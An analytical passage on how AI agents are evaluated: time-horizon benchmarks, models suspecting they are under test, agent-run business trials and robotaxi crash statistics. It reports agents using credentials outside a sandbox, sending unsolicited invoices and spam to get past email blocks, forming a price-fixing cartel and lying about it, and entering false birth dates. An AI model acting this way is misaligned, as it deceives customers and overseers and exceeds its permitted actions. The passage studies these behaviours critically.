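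In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot and describes weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

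Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

An agent's time horizon measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can leave the agent alone for 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person would. The turn lengths that Anthropic published for Claude Code, by contrast, measure the agent's own working time. At the 50% horizon, the agent is also predicted to fail half the time, and a user can't tell from the horizon which tasks it will fail.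 For example, on tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges few of them punish mistakes. A refund agent that pays the wrong person, by contrast, usually can't try again. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

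OpenAI's figures on its researchers' own tasks allow a rough comparison. Its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2.2 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam also puts the task length for 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible tasks, and at about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

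These comparisons show that a benchmark horizon doesn't guarantee the same performance on the job, but they exaggerate the agents' weakness. METR's human testers were new to each task, and someone who knows the code could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as four hours might therefore count as 24 minutes inside OpenAI. Success rates also differed widely from the average depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Even an apparently finished assignment can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, so the agents save less human time than the success rate suggests.

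Time horizons don't include cost either. METR has proposed a separate measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Above those budgets, people achieved more for the same money. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

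### When a model suspects a test

Even a realistic test may not predict what an agent does at work if the model can tell the test from real work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* states that the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave, such as access to a password it has no permission to use.

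A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently when it doesn't. An easy way to find out is to compare runs with and without the suspicion, but testers can't do this well when nearly every run includes it. Only about 40 of 1,000 runs would be free of stated suspicion. If the model broke no rules in those 40, the failure rate in such runs could still plausibly be as high as 7%. The model might also suspect a test without writing that it does.

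How well test results carry over to real work depends on how often the model suspects that a real job is a test. If it thinks almost every real job might be a test, its good behavior in tests is likely to continue for as long as it can't tell the two apart. The tests are much weaker evidence if it rarely suspects this during real jobs.

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 have the same difficulty. The model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted software environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Suspicion probably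 doesn't fully explain the low rate, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate was similar, at 3.3%.

Evidence from real use can fill part of this gap. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as separate parts of oversight. The retailer could record every file the agent opens and every payment it attempts while handling real requests, then compare the rate of forbidden actions with the rate in its earlier tests. It could also occasionally place orders through its ordinary website and ask for refunds that the policy forbids, to see how the agent responds when nothing about the request looks like a test.

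## Trials in which agents run real businesses

Several companies have put an agent in charge of a whole business, with its own stock, prices and bank account, and used profit as the score. Customers spend their money only on things they want, so no grader has to guess whether a client would accept the work. Profit also accounts for costs, so an agent that spends $150 producing something worth $40 shows a loss. The tester doesn't choose the tasks, so the agent also faces problems that a benchmark might leave out, such as a failed card payment or an employee who turns up late.

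Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI, made the best-known proposal of this kind. In his "modern Turing test", an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million (Fortune, 2023). The agent would research a product to sell online, generate blueprints for it and find a manufacturer, according to a description quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*. Suleyman predicted in 2023 that AI would be creating and selling products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. He repeated the challenge in January 2026, in wording that requires the agent to make the money legally (quoted in Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

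A tenfold return is an odd pass mark because many competent shopkeepers never achieve one, so an agent that fails may still be good at business. An agent can also pass by luck. If it staked all its money on a fair bet paying ten times the stake, it would pass 10% of the time, and a company that ran ten such agents could expect one to pass and advertise that result. Suleyman's agent has to sell a product instead of gambling, but product launches depend on luck too.

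### Project Vend

The first well-documented trial involved much less money. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

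The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to people who asked, announced that it would stop, and resumed within days. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Around April 1, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

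Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave it a customer database, a web browser, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic also added two more agents, one to act as chief executive and one to make custom merchandise.

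Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most useful changes. The AI chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and the staff were tiring of asking for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one cause.

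The agents also still needed a lot of help. They couldn't pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents were about to agree to a contract banned by a 1958 law on onion futures. Another employee had to tell Claudius that it couldn't hire a security guard, especially at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

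Tougher customers undid much of the progress. Anthropic installed the system in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the system also ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Profits from sales to friendly colleagues are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform when customers try to cheat it.

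### A shop and a café with paid staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude. Luna orders the stock, sets prices, interviews applicants and plans shifts. The shop's first two full-time workers did the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs them (Fortune, 2026).

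After five months, $61,186 remained, according to *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* in the Russian magazine Профиль. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 and Andon Labs's AI bill from Anthropic at about the same. Luna had calculated that the shop needed around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The shop was taking in about $130 a day.

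The shop probably lost more than its bank balance suggests. It started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and ended with $61,000, so it spent $59,000 from the account. But five months' rent is $37,500, and two full-time workers at an assumed $20 an hour would cost another $32,000 over 20 weeks. Those two costs total $69,500, even before buying stock, so Andon Labs probably paid some costs separately. If it paid both the rent and the AI bill separately, the shop lost about $96,000 rather than the $39,000 drop in its bank balance.

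Luna made several mistakes, some of them expensive. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. The article also reports a $62,000 loss, but that figure appears to be the remaining balance. According to etailment, Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

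Luna's best-known decision was less independent than its publicity suggested, and a fair log would record human help at every stage. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) broke the news of the shop's first dismissal, of a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. An Andon Labs employee told it to look for the policy, and Luna recommended a formal warning. The employee then mentioned earlier formal talks with the worker and asked whether the shop was the right place for this person. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, conceded that this was a leading question, according to Профиль. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, which staff reviewed and carried out.

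The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. By May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left (AP, 2026). In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

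### Bottleneck Labs' runs of 24 and 72 hours

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents more freedom and much less time. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing iPhone app with 61 users. It had an unlocked computer, an email account, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. It finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs reports a loss of $447 in its headline, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

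The agent made some legitimate improvements to the app's code but struggled to advertise. Bot detectors kept it off several websites, and the people running the trial had mistakenly given it some faulty payment tools. Its only spending was $99.50 on a campaign to hire 50 testers, who would raise the user count and had an incentive to buy the app. It also sent existing users a lot of email and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. When a filter blocked it from a patients' forum, the forum's founder, who had no connection with the trial, agreed to post about the app on its behalf.

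The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. The businesses spent about $360 in cash, and running the models cost around $2,800.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reviewed strangers' code without being asked. After email providers blocked its messages, it sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350, because the payment company would email them to the recipients. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so many offers that one job seeker started a public thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and cancelled the invoices, but in Qwen's case it acted only after recipients had complained about spam. Most of the other agents were idle for much of the time, one of them for over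 40 hours straight.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published its next trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in December 2026. Three newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The rules required the agents to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and make refunds easy. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

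In this table, spending is each model's total loss plus its revenue.

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 | $447 | $0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $0.09 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses, and Astra came closest to doing that, spending only $65 per business on advertising. It applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but had based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

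Doing nothing can be a good business decision, since a merchant who expects to get back only 41 cents of each dollar spent should stop spending. But a ranking by profit gives the same score to an agent that stays idle because it correctly foresees a loss and to one that is unable to sell anything. When every active business loses money, such a ranking also penalizes the agents that try hardest.

Claude made sales in four of its five businesses, while the other two models made sales in one of their ten. Claude's funeral-program business had the highest revenue of all 15, $338, and the largest loss, $503. Faisal reports that all 12 sales came through Google ads, and that Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and advertising and no extra cost per order, Claude would have made about 26 sales and lost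 about $14 per business, which would have put it first.

Each model ran only five businesses, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. The average losses of Astra and Claude differ by $113, with a standard error of about $88. Those of Claude and Neon differ by $54, with a standard error of about $83. Only the gap between Astra and Neon is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence that Claude sells best is stronger than the evidence that Astra avoids losses better than Claude.

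It is also unclear how much humans helped. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra requested it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other models sent to a human. While working with less help, Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude refused to do, and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Judged only by the number of requests for help, Neon's conduct would rank above Claude's.

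The losses don't include the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Bottleneck Labs paid about $400 to run each agent for 72 hours. At that rate, the computing would have cost more than any of the three models lost on average.

### Simulated profits and dishonest ones

Agents have done much better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The agent's score is the average of five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average and that Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. Much newer models later lost money in every business on MMM-Bench.

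The two tests differ in task and length as well as realism. The simulated agent runs one simple kind of business for a year, while the agents on MMM-Bench had to invent a business and find its first customers in three days. Still, agents in the real trials met obstacles that a simulation can easily leave out, such as bot filters and sign-up forms that ask for a birth date.

A good balance in a simulation may also be less impressive than it looks. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a Princeton test in which agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. A simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the agents. Without that baseline, readers might have overestimated the business sense of the few profitable models.

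Some of the simulated profit came from bad conduct. In a version of Vending-Bench where several agents compete, Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. According to a podcast summary by dataqbs (2026), a later model, Opus 4.7, deceived suppliers and customers but lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. However, etailment reports that Petersson has pointed to other tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A score based only on profit rewards dishonesty whenever it increases profit.

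Such profit shouldn't count as success, because the owner of a real business would have to answer for how the agent earned it. A short trial makes this problem worse, since complaints, refunds and lawsuits mostly arrive after it ends. If a few strangers had paid Qwen's invoices, Qwen would have led Bottleneck Labs' results. Testers could subtract refunds and fines from the score, but fraud that nobody reports would still count as profit. A better success criterion would list forbidden acts and fail any run in which the agent commits one, with the profit reported separately. The list has to include more than the illegal acts excluded by Suleyman's "legally", because an owner could also be ashamed of legal ones, such as emailing the same job seeker three times a day.

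### What a stronger trial would look like

None of these trials included people running similar businesses under the same conditions, so the losses don't show that the agents did worse than people would have. Someone with $1,000 and 77 hours to invent a company would probably lose money too, and a new shop with a $7,500 rent could easily lose money for five months under a human manager.

The testers also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells Claude, and Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening its platform to others. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing. Its founders told Observer that they want to find out what agents can and can't handle and to improve the benchmarks. Both companies have published many embarrassing results, so they don't seem to be hiding failures.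 But a failure such as buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove makes a better story than a routine coffee order, so readers may overestimate how often things go wrong.

A stronger trial could start with existing businesses of one kind, such as small online shops with a year of accounts. The testers would randomly assign each shop to an agent, an experienced human manager or a simple rule, such as reordering whatever sold last month and leaving prices unchanged. Every shop would get the same capital and pay for its own computing, rent and wages, including the hours people spend supervising it or stepping in to fix problems. An outside accountant would keep the books and leave them open for several months after the trial, so that late refunds and disputes count in each shop's results.

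In MMM-Bench, Andon Labs had each model run five businesses. Losses among businesses run by the same model had a standard deviation of about $120, so Andon Labs would have needed about 23 businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $100 in average loss between two models. At the average losses it saw, that would have cost about $12,600 for all three models, plus computing.

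The length of a trial is harder to get right. A year would cover Christmas, slow months and returning customers, but by the end AI developers would have replaced the models several times. The testers could let each agent switch to newer models as they appear, as a real owner would. The trial would then measure how well a continually updated service runs a shop, which is what a buyer needs to know, although it wouldn't show which model was responsible for the results.

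## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Driverless taxis have the longest public record of any autonomous system. Unlike the business trials, they also have a comparison group, because people drive in the same cities and police record many of their crashes. The comparison is still difficult because companies and human drivers report different things, and the taxis drive a different mix of streets.

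### From desert races to paid rides

In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across roughly 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course the next year, and six finished a 2007 race through a mock town with traffic. These races showed that prototypes could drive themselves on a closed course. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

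Waymo then tested its cars for years on public roads with an employee behind the wheel. These miles are weak evidence of how safely the cars drive alone, because the employee prevents some crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) therefore includes simulated collisions that might have happened if the employee hadn't taken over. Its 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but severe collisions are much rarer, so detecting differences in their rate takes more miles.

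Waymo started testing without a driver in Phoenix in 2017. California first allowed driverless testing and deployment on April 2, 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That October, Waymo received the state's first permit to test without a safety driver, as Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded it to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

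A company in California still needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to move from testing with a safety driver to driverless testing and then to deployment. The DMV's April 2026 rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, Automotive Fleet reports. Robotaxi companies must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the new rules don't change, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

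The 50,000-mile requirement can expose a very bad system, but it can't show that a car drives as safely as a person. Human drivers average about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a better than even chance of covering that distance without a crash.

### A comparison in four steps

*Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, is the most useful independent comparison. It covers 2021 to 2024.

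1. They chose a severity: crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Federal rules had required companies to report far smaller incidents, so the authors read the descriptions and judged each one, and at least two of the three had to agree or all three discussed the case. After they removed duplicates, private property, incidents that weren't really crashes and cars under manual control, 736 crashes remained. They judged 159 of these to be reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.
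2. They divided the 64 crashes by the 49.96 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver.
3. They built a human rate from police records and government mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate. This gave 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles.
4. They divided the first rate by the second:

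(64 ÷ 49.96) ÷ (901,525 ÷ 221,992) = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 0.32.

Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human count is so large. The relative standard error for a count of 64 is about 1/√64, or 12.5%. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate by e^(1.96/8) gives the lower and upper ends of the ratio's confidence interval.

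The precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had, and hardly at all on that fleet's share of national mileage. This also answers an objection from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reported in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), that Waymo has driven only a tiny share of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023.

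Crash totals can mislead unless they are divided by miles driven. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but the company had many more cars on the road. The newspaper analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

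The two rates must also measure the same thing. When two cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. The national human rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

### What can bias the ratio

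Counting minor contacts makes driverless cars look worse. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 incidents involving driverless Waymos, instead of 64, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, or 83% *above* the human rate.

Unreported crashes by human drivers also bias the ratio against driverless cars. Drivers in the US fail to report about half of all crashes and about a third of crashes with injuries, while robotaxi companies have cameras on their cars and are legally required to report crashes. Teoh and colleagues partly avoided this problem by considering which crashes a person would have reported, but that depends on their judgment.

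The choice of roads can bias the ratio either way. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. That suggests Waymo drove more on slow streets, where crashes do less harm, which would make its injury record look better than it should. But its cars also spend much of their time in dense city centers, where crashes are more frequent than in the suburbs that the human figures include.

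Empty cars also lower the injury count for driverless cars, because they have no passengers to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in several companies' driverless crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference in injury rates between driverless and human crashes.

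Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Airbag deployments are therefore a good check on the injury figures, and they fell by about as much. Putting fewer people in danger is also a benefit, as long as robotaxis don't add so many empty trips that total crashes rise.

Critics can also object that average human drivers are too low a standard, since they include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested a stricter standard, people driving recent models, over about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than this group, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than drivers in general. Having newer cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. Neither comparison shows how Waymo's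 cars perform against sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's researchers have published two peer-reviewed comparisons in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. The second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

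Waymo now updates these results on its safety page. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports, and the confidence intervals assume the human rate is known exactly.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
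|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Nearly half its remaining injury crashes (88 of 183) were front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. In the IIHS data, the Waymo was usually the car in front in such collisions. Waymo cars hit another car from behind at a rate 91% lower than the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

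The intervals in the table don't include uncertainty about the human rate, which is the larger problem. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found only 1.27 in police records. Waymo adjusts its figure for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and the same adjustment would raise the IIHS figure to 1.87. With that adjustment, the two sources almost agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles, so most of the San Francisco gap probably comes from the different areas they cover. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used county data and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most.

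Waymo's method fits its cars' routes better, but the overall result depends heavily on it because San Francisco accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. With the corrected IIHS rate for that city, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71% instead of 82%. Waymo would still have about a third fewer injury crashes than human drivers under a deliberately harsh calculation that also omits the correction for unreported crashes and, using Jang's figures, treats every Waymo as if it had carried passengers. The size of the benefit on these streets is therefore uncertain, but the existence of some benefit is well supported.

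The totals also combine many software versions, so they don't describe any single version of the system. An example on Waymo's page uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. If the counting rules haven't changed, there were only 46 more in the next 200 million miles, which is about half the earlier rate.

### Too few deaths to settle the question

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths as a separate category because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. The available numbers support that. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would be about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco and Arizona, and a third in Dallas in August 2026, after these figures end. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, but a fair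 comparison would count all three because the human rate also includes drivers who weren't at fault.

If those two are the only fatal crashes in the period, they are weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths.

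Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if its software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since the software doesn't drink or speed. The second is more informative, although it depends on how accurately Waymo's own simulator reproduces real traffic.

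### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a problem is the kind of fallback that a level 4 car must be able to perform by itself, but here it made the situation much worse, and the car did not detect that.

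Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and later accepted a federal consent order over its incomplete reporting. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

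A crash count would have recorded one pedestrian injury in a collision that a human driver started, but not the dragging, which regulators most needed to know about. Companies write the reports behind the federal crash data themselves, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read. The wording can also mislead a reader about who hit whom. When Jang had a language model classify crashes from the descriptions, it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the driverless car had struck something, according to the recorded contact points.

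Cruise's crash rates had given some warning. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars had about 59 crashes per million miles in their pilot and 64 in commercial service, compared with 14 for Waymo's driverless pilot and 15.5 for Uber's human drivers. Cruise's rates were based on only about 727,000 miles, and different hours and streets may explain part of the gap, but a crash rate about four times Waymo's needed an explanation.

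Researchers can also drop Cruise from their data by accident. In reports of driverless crashes, Waymo entered the operator type as "none", while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A study that used this filter would leave out Cruise, the company that failed, but would still appear to cover the industry.

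### Tesla's million miles

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, at first carried safety monitors. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides without a monitor in the car, but *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) reported that the monitors were following in other cars. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision by August.

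Tesla announced on September 3 that its fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo has driven over 270 times as far. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, so even if Tesla's fleet had none in its first million miles, its true rate could plausibly be twice that of human drivers.

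A single total is also much less useful than the monthly or city-by-city mileage that researchers need. Waymo was the only company that voluntarily published its driverless mileage in enough detail for the IIHS study. For Tesla, a fair comparison would also need the hours of operation, because crash rates are generally higher late at night. Tesla's Austin service closed at 10 p.m. until early October, when Tesla extended it to 11 p.m. Comparing its cars with people who drive at all hours would therefore favor Tesla.

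Federal crash reports do cover Tesla. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), Motorhead, a pseudonymous critic of the company, counted five robotaxi crashes in which remote operators had intervened, and argued that robotaxi crashes were growing faster than mileage. The interventions don't determine the cars' SAE level, which depends on their design, but they are a reason to publish how often remote staff drive. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's new Cybercab one day after its Austin launch (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The public evidence shows that Tesla runs cars without a person on board, but it isn't enough to compare their safety with human drivers'.

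### Safety cases

Crash statistics are available only after the cars have driven, so regulators need other evidence before they allow a new system on the road. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California's 2026 rules require one covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

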